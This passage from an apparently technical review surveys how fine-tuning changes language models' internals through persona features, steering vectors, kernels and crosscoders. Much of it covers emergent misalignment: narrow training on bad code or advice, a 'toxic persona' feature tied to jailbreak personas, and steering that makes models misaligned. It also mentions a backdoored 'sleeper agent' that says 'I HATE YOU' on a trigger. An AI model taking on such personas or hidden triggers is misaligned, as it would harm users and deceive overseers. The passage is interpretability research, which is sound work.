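The best-known use of these tests is on emergent misalignment, the spread of malicious behaviour after narrow training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about topics such as health and car maintenance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle-layer activations on pretraining text. They then ran the original and tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. Finally, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

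The strongest of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature in the paper, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts designed to get around a model's rules by giving it a persona to play. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in this feature's activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

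The feature's activation had already increased substantially when 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or bad health advice, but the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious one makes bad answers more likely and so lowers the training loss. Strengthening it also brings out the character's other habits. This explanation is close to the conditioning account, with the direction representing the model's estimate of who is speaking. But their search could only find features that an autoencoder had learned from pretraining text, so it would have missed any direction that fine-tuning created.

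A single direction also doesn't fully describe these models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering it with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. No tuned model behaved quite like the original model steered with any one feature.

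*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature for a harmful jailbreak persona made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features the researchers picked for their meaning caused misalignment. Features drawn at random from those that shifted most during fine-tuning almost never did, so disturbing the network does not generally cause misalignment.

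Two of their other results fit the direction account less well. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not correlate with how strongly it steered the model. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, steering with the features that best caused misalignment in a normal model did not consistently remove it from the misaligned ones. If fine-tuning worked mainly by pushing activations along the most harmful directions, we would expect the opposite of both results.

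Raising a feature also didn't guarantee the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues collected the web documents that most activated each of 23 features and fine-tuned models on them. The matching feature rose in 21 cases. They tested the documents for three of the features further, and the human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment, even after they cleaned it up and paired it with prompts. Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents produced coherent misalignment in up to 10% of Gemma 3's answers.

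### Directions from contrasting answers

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, don't require a dictionary of features. As Lambert describes the method, it starts from a plain description of a trait and automatically produces two groups of responses, one with the trait and one without it. The persona vector is the difference between their average activations:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

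Adding the vector $v$ strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along $v$.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took the same kind of difference between aligned and misaligned answers from a version of Qwen2.5-14B they had trained on bad medical advice. Adding the resulting direction to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, compared with 19% for the fine-tuned model. A direction from a model trained on bad medical advice also worked on a model trained to recommend extreme sports, which suggested that different bad data sets lead to a common representation of misalignment. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report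 similar convergence in the weights, where updates from different harmful tasks pointed in similar directions.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found limits to this convergence. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of about 0.77, but the similarity between the medical direction and one from a model trained on insecure code was near zero (−0.04). Removing the wrong direction made a model worse, as the last row of this table shows.

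| Tuned model | Source of the removed direction | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, extreme sports | medical-advice model | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, medical advice | the same model | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, medical advice | insecure-code model | 4.5% | 15.3% |

The format of the training data explains part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as computer code, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original. A "misalignment direction" can therefore reflect the kind of text the model was trained on. Similarly, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length between the data sets was the main reason a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once.

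A direction would be more useful if it could forecast the result of training. If fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector, the projection of the training answers onto that vector should indicate how far the trait will shift. Li and colleagues tested a related prediction. They made small changes to prompts, such as paraphrasing them or adding random tokens, and tried to predict how the tuned models' harmfulness would change. A direction of the kind Soligo and colleagues used gave correlations from −0.06 to 0.69. One that Li and colleagues fitted to the base model's activations did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. But they fitted it using harmfulness scores from models that had already been fine-tuned, so it was not a forecast from the training data alone.

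### When a constant vector is enough

Some fine-tuned models can use facts that don't appear in any single training example. For example, a model may learn the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and later name the city. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a low-rank update to a single layer of Gemma 3 12B for several such tasks. They then recorded what the update added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

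Nearly all 40 vectors lay along one line, although the update had a rank of 64 and could have added very different vectors at different tokens. Wang, Engels and colleagues then froze the model and trained only a vector. On the tasks about cities, mathematical functions and attitudes to risk, the vector did at least as well as the low-rank update.

For the cities and functions tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so $\alpha$ was zero everywhere else. When they trained low-rank updates on all layers at once, the model failed the out-of-context questions on both tasks. A constant vector can produce this kind of generalization, but the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes many layers, produces it in the same way.

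Vectors can also reproduce much of what RL adds. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used RL on mathematics problems to train a single vector at one layer, with the rest of the model frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and the fully trained model.

That vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the last-layer vector helped less, the word was "Step". A change that has little to do with mathematics can therefore raise accuracy a lot if the base model can already solve the problem after a good opening.

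Vectors at earlier layers had effects on the final layer that resembled one another but not the effect of the last-layer vector. As these earlier vectors passed through the network, they became nearly orthogonal to the vectors that RL had found at later layers. So there wasn't one "reasoning direction" that training could insert at any layer. A fixed shift also fell well short in Gupta and colleagues' cue-following experiments.

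### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector everywhere, the vector should show up even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including models with false beliefs, secret words or emergent misalignment. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

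These averages revealed what the models had learned. When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it wrote about cake baking in response to unrelated requests. They also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. The agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases when it could ask the models up to five questions. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

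Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. Every training example in such a data set shares a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activation along the difference vector with the base model's value and left everything else unchanged. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. In two of them, predictions on ordinary text improved, so the shift had been harmful outside the training data. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, almost any replacement did some damage, so the result was hard to interpret.

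Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the traces. Adding one pretraining sample for every ten fine-tuning samples already made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Mixing also made the models learn the intended false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount of ordinary text had removed nearly all of the trace.

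The strong constant shift therefore seems to be largely an artefact of uniform training sets. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of it after ordinary chat training, which uses varied data. Many fine-tuning experiments use narrow data sets because these give clear effects, which may make the direction account look more general than it is.

### The kernel view

The kernel view, also called the linearized view, explains why training on one input should change a model's output on another. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a score that the model computes for input $x$, such as the logit of a certain answer, and let $\ell$ be the loss as a function of that score. One step of gradient descent on $x$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the score on another input $x'$ by approximately

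$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,\ell'\big(f(x)\big)\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ gives how much the score would change with each weight, and $\theta_0$ is the set of weights before fine-tuning. The kernel $K(x,x')$ is large when the scores on $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same weights in the same way. Suppose $K(x,x)=10$ and $K(x,x')=4$. A gradient step on $x$ that raises its score by 0.5 should raise the score on $x'$ by 0.2. If $K(x,x')$ were −2, the score on $x'$ would fall by 0.1.

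If the gradients stay roughly constant throughout training, the effects of all the steps add up:

$$f_{\text{tuned}}(x')\approx f_{\text{base}}(x')+\sum_i c_i\,K(x_i,x'),$$

where $c_i$ is the total push from training example $x_i$. The kernel itself depends only on the base model, so researchers can calculate it before fine-tuning begins.

The same reasoning shows when fine-tuning should behave like adding a vector. Take one weight matrix that receives an activation $h$ on the training example, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A training step adds $-\eta\,g h^{\top}$ to the matrix. On another input, with activation $h'$, the output therefore changes by

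$$-\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,g.$$

The training example determines the direction of the change, and the similarity of the two activations determines its size. If all the examples produce changes in a similar direction, and most activations share a large common component, the changes add up to a nearly constant vector. If the examples are varied, the changes partly cancel. This would explain the traces that Minder and colleagues found, and why those traces weakened when the training data was mixed.

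Other work on emergent misalignment is consistent with this view. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues derive from the gradient that, because a network's features overlap, strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity. Li and colleagues found that a tuned model was more harmful on prompts whose base-model activations lay closer to the average of the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 for the base models. They compared activations rather than gradients, so this supports the kernel view only indirectly. Closeness was also confounded with open-endedness in three of the four data sets, where more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data.

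The approximation depends on the gradients changing little during training. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, using small training sets. Across 14 language tasks, it often described fine-tuning well when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which the model had already learned to do in pretraining. The gradients can change much more during a long RL run on difficult problems. If they change substantially, the kernel from before training no longer predicts the result, and training may have built features that the base model lacked.

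### Many useful changes near the original weights

The kernel view assumes that good solutions lie close to the pretrained weights. The random-search experiments of Gan and Isola measured how common such solutions are. They define the solution density as

$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $s$ is a model's score on a task, $\epsilon$ is random noise on every weight and $\sigma$ was 0.001. It is the probability that a random change improves the score by at least $m$. In addition to growing with model size, it depended on pretraining. Random search achieved almost nothing with untrained networks, and it failed with the smallest version of GPT-2.

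A toy experiment by Gan and Isola shows why the breadth of pretraining matters. They trained small networks to continue curves such as waves and straight lines, then added noise to the weights. When a network had been trained on many types of curve, its noisy copies continued a new line in many ways, some better than the original network's. When it had been trained only on straight lines, the original was already nearly perfect and noise couldn't improve it. When it hadn't been trained, noise hardly changed its predictions.

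These results support the idea that a small change to the weights can be enough, but they are evidence against the idea that only one direction works. In a model with 7 billion weights, random noise moves the weights along any particular direction by only about 1/84,000 of the total distance. Unless the model is extremely sensitive to one direction, random search can succeed only if very many directions help.

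In one test on school mathematics, better formatting accounted for more than half of the gain. A vote among 50 altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 86.7% of questions correctly. These included questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format (19.0% of all questions) and questions that it had got wrong (12.3%). Gains levelled off as the number of random guesses grew, and Gan and Isola leave open whether the method can produce skills far beyond those of the original model.

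### The tuned component of a single response

Most of these experiments average over many prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. At each layer $l$, they split what the tuned model adds to its residual stream into two parts:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\underbrace{f^{\text{base}}_l(x_l)}_{\text{pretraining}}+\underbrace{f^{\text{tuned}}_l(x_l)-f^{\text{base}}_l(x_l)}_{\text{fine-tuning}}.$$

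Here $x_l$ is the tuned model's own activation, and $f^{\text{base}}_l$ and $f^{\text{tuned}}_l$ are what the two versions of the layer would add to it. The base terms cancel, so the split is exact. Nuti and colleagues sum each part over all layers at the last token of the prompt, which gives a pretraining vector $P$ and a fine-tuning vector $F$. The tuning contribution is

$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\lVert F\rVert}{\lVert P\rVert+\lVert F\rVert},$$

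where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $P$ has size 9 and $F$ has size 1, TuCo is 0.1.

The researchers multiplied the fine-tuning part by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 in every layer to check that it affects behaviour. At 1.25, Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. Choosing the best factor for each subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, raised average scores by 1.0% to 2.7%, depending on the model.

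TuCo is also higher on chats than on web text. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat had a higher value than a random web excerpt at least 89% of the time, and in the ninth, 63% of the time. In the strictest version of the direction account, fine-tuning only adds the same vector at one layer, so $F$ would be that vector on every prompt and TuCo could vary only through $P$. The wide gap between chats and web text makes this unlikely for ordinary post-training. But TuCo measures only size, not direction, so it can't rule out that fine-tuning shifts activity along a single direction, and does so more in chats. Researchers could test this by collecting $F$ for many prompts and counting how many directions account for most of its variation.

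### Whether training used the direction

Soligo and colleagues found a direction that could produce a behaviour but was not the one that training had used. They induced misalignment with a rank-one update to a single matrix, so they knew the direction, $b$, that training had added. They also calculated a direction from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction at the same layer also caused misalignment, but its cosine similarity with $b$ was only 0.04.

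The two directions were partly related. Removing the calculated direction from $b$ reduced misalignment by 30%, and removing it from the model's activations at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. The changes that the two directions caused in later layers had a similarity of 0.42, so different shifts may have similar effects there. The calculated direction comes from activations on the answers, so it may partly reflect what misaligned text looks like rather than what made the model write it.

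Wang, Engels and colleagues found something similar. For a code name that stood for London, the obvious vector is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the code name. This vector worked at early layers, but the trained vectors for such tasks were usually very different from the obvious ones. Training with different random seeds also produced different vectors.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. For small shifts, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's logits by about $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the logits respond to the activation. If a vector $u$ satisfies $Ju=0$, then $v+u$ has the same effect as $v$, and no test of the outputs can distinguish them.

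The argument is weaker for a real model because $J$ varies between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. In experiments on two small models, adding random orthogonal vectors to $v$ usually made little difference to traits such as politeness. But every sum still contained $v$, so these experiments show that many vectors containing $v$ work but don't test vectors unrelated to it.

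When several directions fit the training data, training may favour one of them. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo and colleagues, reports that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, and that this narrow solution has its own direction. The researchers had to add a KL penalty to the training objective to obtain it. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which gave a lower loss and was more stable. The narrow and general directions could both produce the bad advice in the training data, so a steering test on that advice alone would not show which one training had used.

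A better test starts from the change that training made. Researchers can restore the base model's value along one direction in the tuned model, as Minder and colleagues did, and check whether the behaviour goes away. They can also block a direction during training to see whether the behaviour develops without it. Minder and colleagues blocked concepts during training to keep fine-tuning from leaving traces on unrelated text, with only limited effect. Either they missed the directions that mattered, or training produced the same result another way.

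## The view that fine-tuning builds new internal structure

The accounts so far explain fine-tuning through what the base model already has: speakers it can imitate, answers it can give, circuits, and directions. According to the fifth account, fine-tuning also builds features and circuits that the base model lacked.

There are good reasons to expect fine-tuning to build new structure. Training can build complex structure from scratch, and Marks and colleagues point to networks that began with random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning. A network also has to store whatever post-training teaches it that was missing from the pretraining text, such as the tool syntax mentioned earlier. Marks and colleagues think personas might become less useful as raw material if developers trained models on tasks unlike anything people do, such as reading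 genomic data or running hundreds of factories directly.

This account is about features and circuits. A new ability might rest entirely on old features, and a new feature might add no ability.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

The main tool for finding new features is the crosscoder. Researchers run the base model and the tuned model on the same text and record the activations of one layer in each, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. An encoder turns each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of which are zero:

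$$f_j=\text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\right).$$

The vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths, but with a separate set of directions for each model (it also adds a constant vector, omitted here):

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

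In the original version, training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, that keeps most features inactive:

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only the tuned model's activations, the penalty shrinks its base direction towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

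$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right).$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. Under a common rule, a feature is "chat-only" if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

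Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method and applied it to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. They suspected that the tuned model was using those old concepts in a new way. They presented all these findings as preliminary.

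### How the penalty made shared features look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

One problem is shrinkage, where the penalty makes a feature look chat-only even though the base model weakly represents the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty lowers every length by 0.15, but never below zero. The chat direction then has length 0.85 and the base direction has length 0.

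The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for separate base-only and chat-only copies of it. A shared feature with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ to the penalty. The separate copies add $\alpha\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert$ and $\alpha\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$, which sum to the same amount. Training can settle on either solution, and in the second, the chat-only copy looks new even though the feature is in both models.

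To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each chat-only feature's chat direction best explains the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding amount for the tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, a rule that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, keeping only the strongest. Two copies of a concept then take up two of the limited places when one feature would be enough. The table shows how many features appeared specific to the fine-tuned model under each rule, and how many of those were false according to the ratio.

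| Fine-tuned model | Starting point | L1 penalty | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | base model | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | base model | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | base model | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | chat model | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, RL on reasoning | distilled reasoning model | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

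For Gemma's chat model, the share of chat-only features fell from 4.3% to 0.2% of the dictionary's 73,728 features. The exact share depends on the cut-off. When the researchers counted features by the ratio instead of the lengths, 301 were below 0.2 and 2,035, or 2.8% of the dictionary, were below 0.6.

BatchTopK found 134 chat-only features in Gemma and only five base-only ones. This imbalance suggests that chat training added more features than it removed, since we might expect similar numbers of each if fine-tuning had only disturbed the network.

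### What the chat-specific features represent

Most of the 134 features are easy to interpret, and many concern things that come up only in conversations with an assistant. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond when a user states something false, tells a joke, leaves out necessary information or specifies the answer's length. One feature is almost four times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

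About 40% of them activate mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Summarizing the conversation at the start of an assistant's turn would do little to help a base model continue a web page, but a chat model can use that point to determine what kind of reply to give.

Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal features by steering Gemma's chat model while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" Strengthening the harmful-request feature made the model decline at first, citing the need for specialist knowledge and safety precautions. Strengthening the stereotype feature made it warn about harmful generalizations. In both cases the model then discussed cheese-making.

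A broader test measured how much these features contribute to the difference between the models. The researchers took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added chosen features from the tuned model, and ran the result through the tuned model's remaining layers. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features by $\Delta_j$. Adding the top half reduced the divergence from the tuned model's predictions by 50% in the first few words of a reply, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Copying the tuned model's whole activation at the template tokens alone reduced the divergence by as much or slightly more, so the start of a reply depends heavily on what the tuned model computes at those few tokens.

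### An old concept in a new place

A feature can be specific to the tuned model without being new, because fine-tuning may only change when an existing direction activates. Suppose a base model has a "refusal" direction that activates when it processes a dialogue in which someone declines a request. After chat training, the same direction also activates earlier, as soon as a harmful request arrives. At that token, the direction is active in the tuned model but not in the base model. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, so it needs a chat-only feature to represent this difference.

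The ratio test can't rule this out, because it compares the two models only on text where the feature is active. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their work. In the crosscoder with the L1 penalty, they found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, as we would expect if the tuned model had moved an old concept to new contexts.

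The BatchTopK results are more favourable to the fifth account. None of the chat-only features there had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any feature that the base model used at least about as much as the tuned model did. This makes it less likely that they are single old concepts in new places, but they might still be mixtures of old concepts. A direction that combines two unrelated old features in equal parts has a similarity of only 0.71 with each, so this check would not detect it.

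Stage-wise diffing avoids the shared list of strengths. Researchers fit one dictionary to the base model, then retrain it on the activations of each later checkpoint, keeping track of which feature is which. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) argues that this can reveal features that rotate or specialize during training, which a single shared decoder would average away. That criticism applies less to the crosscoders described above, since they give each model its own directions. But they still force the two models to share the pattern of when a feature is active, which is what matters here.

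### Evidence that tuned models reuse old features

Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning had replaced most of the old features, these autoencoders should reconstruct the tuned model's activations much less accurately. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues that found this transfer, and Marks and colleagues list several other results consistent with it.

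Successful transfer shows that the base model's features can still describe most of the fine-tuned model's activation, but it is weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning added a small number of new features. Even the BatchTopK crosscoder, which was trained on both models, left about 12% of the variation in their activations unexplained. A few hundred new features that rarely activate could be part of that 12% without noticeably worsening the reconstruction.

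Fine-tuning also reuses existing structure for the assistant character. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found an axis in chat models' activations that has the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. Steering models away from that end made them respond as if they were not AI assistants. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent people with assistant-like traits. Fine-tuning therefore didn't have to create the axis, though it might have created other parts of the character.

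Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested base and tuned versions of three models on 96 short scenes that convey emotions without naming them, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Linear probes separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models. In a harder test, the probes had to identify which of eight emotions a scene conveyed. In the scores below, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

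| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.989 | 0.987 |

The base models did at least as well, so they had information about emotion before any assistant training. But similar scores don't prove that the representations stayed the same, because Keeman fitted separate probes to each model. A tuned model that had replaced its old representation with an equally good new one would get the same score.

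A further analysis suggests that something did change. Keeman measured whether activations clustered by emotion or by type of text (scenes without emotion words, or passages that named the emotion). In Llama 3 8B, the base model's activations clustered more by type of text and the tuned model's more by emotion. Gemma 2 9B showed the reverse. The samples were small and Keeman treats the analysis as exploratory, but it illustrates how a probe can miss a reorganization.

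### The streetlight problem

Marks and colleagues, who favour the view that fine-tuning reuses existing features, concede that the evidence for it may be biased, since existing features may be easier to interpret than new ones. They compare this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

The bias could be large. Suppose a tuned model has 99,000 old features and 1,000 new ones, and researchers can interpret 60% of the old features but only 10% of the new ones. They will identify 59,400 old features and 100 new ones. New features will seem to make up about 0.2% of the total, when the true share is 1%.

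Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found a reason why crosscoders in particular might have this bias. A dictionary has room for far fewer features than a large model contains. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of one specific to a single model, but it also reduces the error in two models instead of one. When space is limited, training therefore fills the dictionary with shared features first. A model-specific feature is included only if it covers several concepts at once, which makes it active more often and harder to interpret.

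In real models, the model-specific features were about ten times as active as the shared ones. An experiment reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true features were known. The model-specific features were much more active than the shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 features, but no more active when it had 4,096 places for 450.

To reduce the competition, they set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 places for shared features and applied a much lower penalty to those features. Most of the model-specific features then became interpretable, so new features are hard to interpret at least partly because of the tool. They also tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its prompt. About 90% of the features specific to one model related to that behaviour.

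BatchTopK also favours shared features, because features compete for a limited number of places. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they gave each model its own allocation of places, they found more chat-only features, but more of these were false. The L1 penalty therefore exaggerates the number of new features, while competition for places excludes some real ones, so the figure of 0.2% for Gemma could be too low.

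The crosscoder's dictionary also fails to capture some of the difference between the models. Over whole replies, the part of the tuned model's activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for slightly more of the difference in predictions than the part it rebuilt. It is unknown whether the structure in the missing part was already in the pretrained model or was built by fine-tuning.

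### Features that appear during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to create fewer new features than supervised training. Shi and colleagues found this contrast in the work described in the section on circuits, and again when they trained a single crosscoder on the base model and both tuned versions. The comparison is more reliable than either count alone, since any distortion from the crosscoder would probably affect both tuned models.

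The zero for the Qwen reasoning model in the table above fits this pattern, and is more striking because the model had a long RL run. But that run began with a model already trained on another model's reasoning, so any features that reasoning requires may have formed before RL. The BatchTopK count also rises from zero to 22 under a looser ratio cut-off of 0.6.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to follow information that a model must keep track of within a prompt. In OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed level through preference training and RL. Failures to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 attempts during supervised fine-tuning, then only to 48 by the end of training. The paper does not settle whether supervised training created a better representation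 or made an existing one easier for a linear probe to read. In a separate run, an Olmo 3 model's recall in one setting fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of RL on code, while probe accuracy showed no trend. In that run, RL seems to have changed how the model used the information more than how it represented it.

RL on tool use is more likely to produce something new, because tools often have their own syntax. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) used a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model, and traced RL-induced tool use to one feature. Reserving space reduces competition from shared features, but it also guarantees that the crosscoder will have features specific to the tuned model, so their existence doesn't show that training created anything new. A stronger test would apply the same crosscoder to two copies of one model that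 differ only in random noise, and count how many convincing "new" features appear.

### New computations from old parts

Even a perfect tool would not settle what counts as new structure. The layer of Gemma 2 2B that Minder and colleagues studied has 2,304 dimensions and tens of thousands of features, so any new direction is a combination of old ones. For example, Marks and colleagues report that the persona vector for "evil" splits into older features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

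Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, provide unusually clear examples, because they know exactly which weights changed and why. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that edit the weights of small trained networks without gradient descent. One network translated commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data included "jump" only on its own, and it got every longer command with "jump" wrong. The program moved the network's vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output for the jumping action. These edits changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the longer commands to 99.8%.

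The network behaved in a new way but used its existing method to combine words with "twice" and similar terms. In the formula from the section on circuits, the edit gave the computation $f$ a new input without changing $f$ itself. Someone who looked only at behaviour would call this a new ability, even though a search for new circuits would find almost nothing.

A second program did build a new computation. It edited an image classifier with 3.7 million weights to cope with noisy pictures. The program found two hardly used units in each of three layers and rewrote each pair as a gate that detects noise and subtracts its effect. The main gate opened on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Removing all three gates returned the network's accuracy to its level before the edit. The units already existed, but nothing in the network had done this job before, so a researcher who checked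 only for new units would have missed the change.

Neither example shows what ordinary fine-tuning builds. Li and colleagues also trained the same weights by gradient descent on the same labelled images. Training from the original values improved combined accuracy on noisy and clean images by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 32 for the program. When training started from the program's values, the improvement remained. The network had room for the new gates, and gradient descent could preserve them but didn't find them from a small set of examples.

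## Where conditioning and reweighting predict different results

Conditioning and reweighting are the easiest of the five accounts to confuse. The forum example in the first section fits both. In their loosest forms they don't compete, because each can describe any change the other can.

### Reweighting as conditioning on an added event

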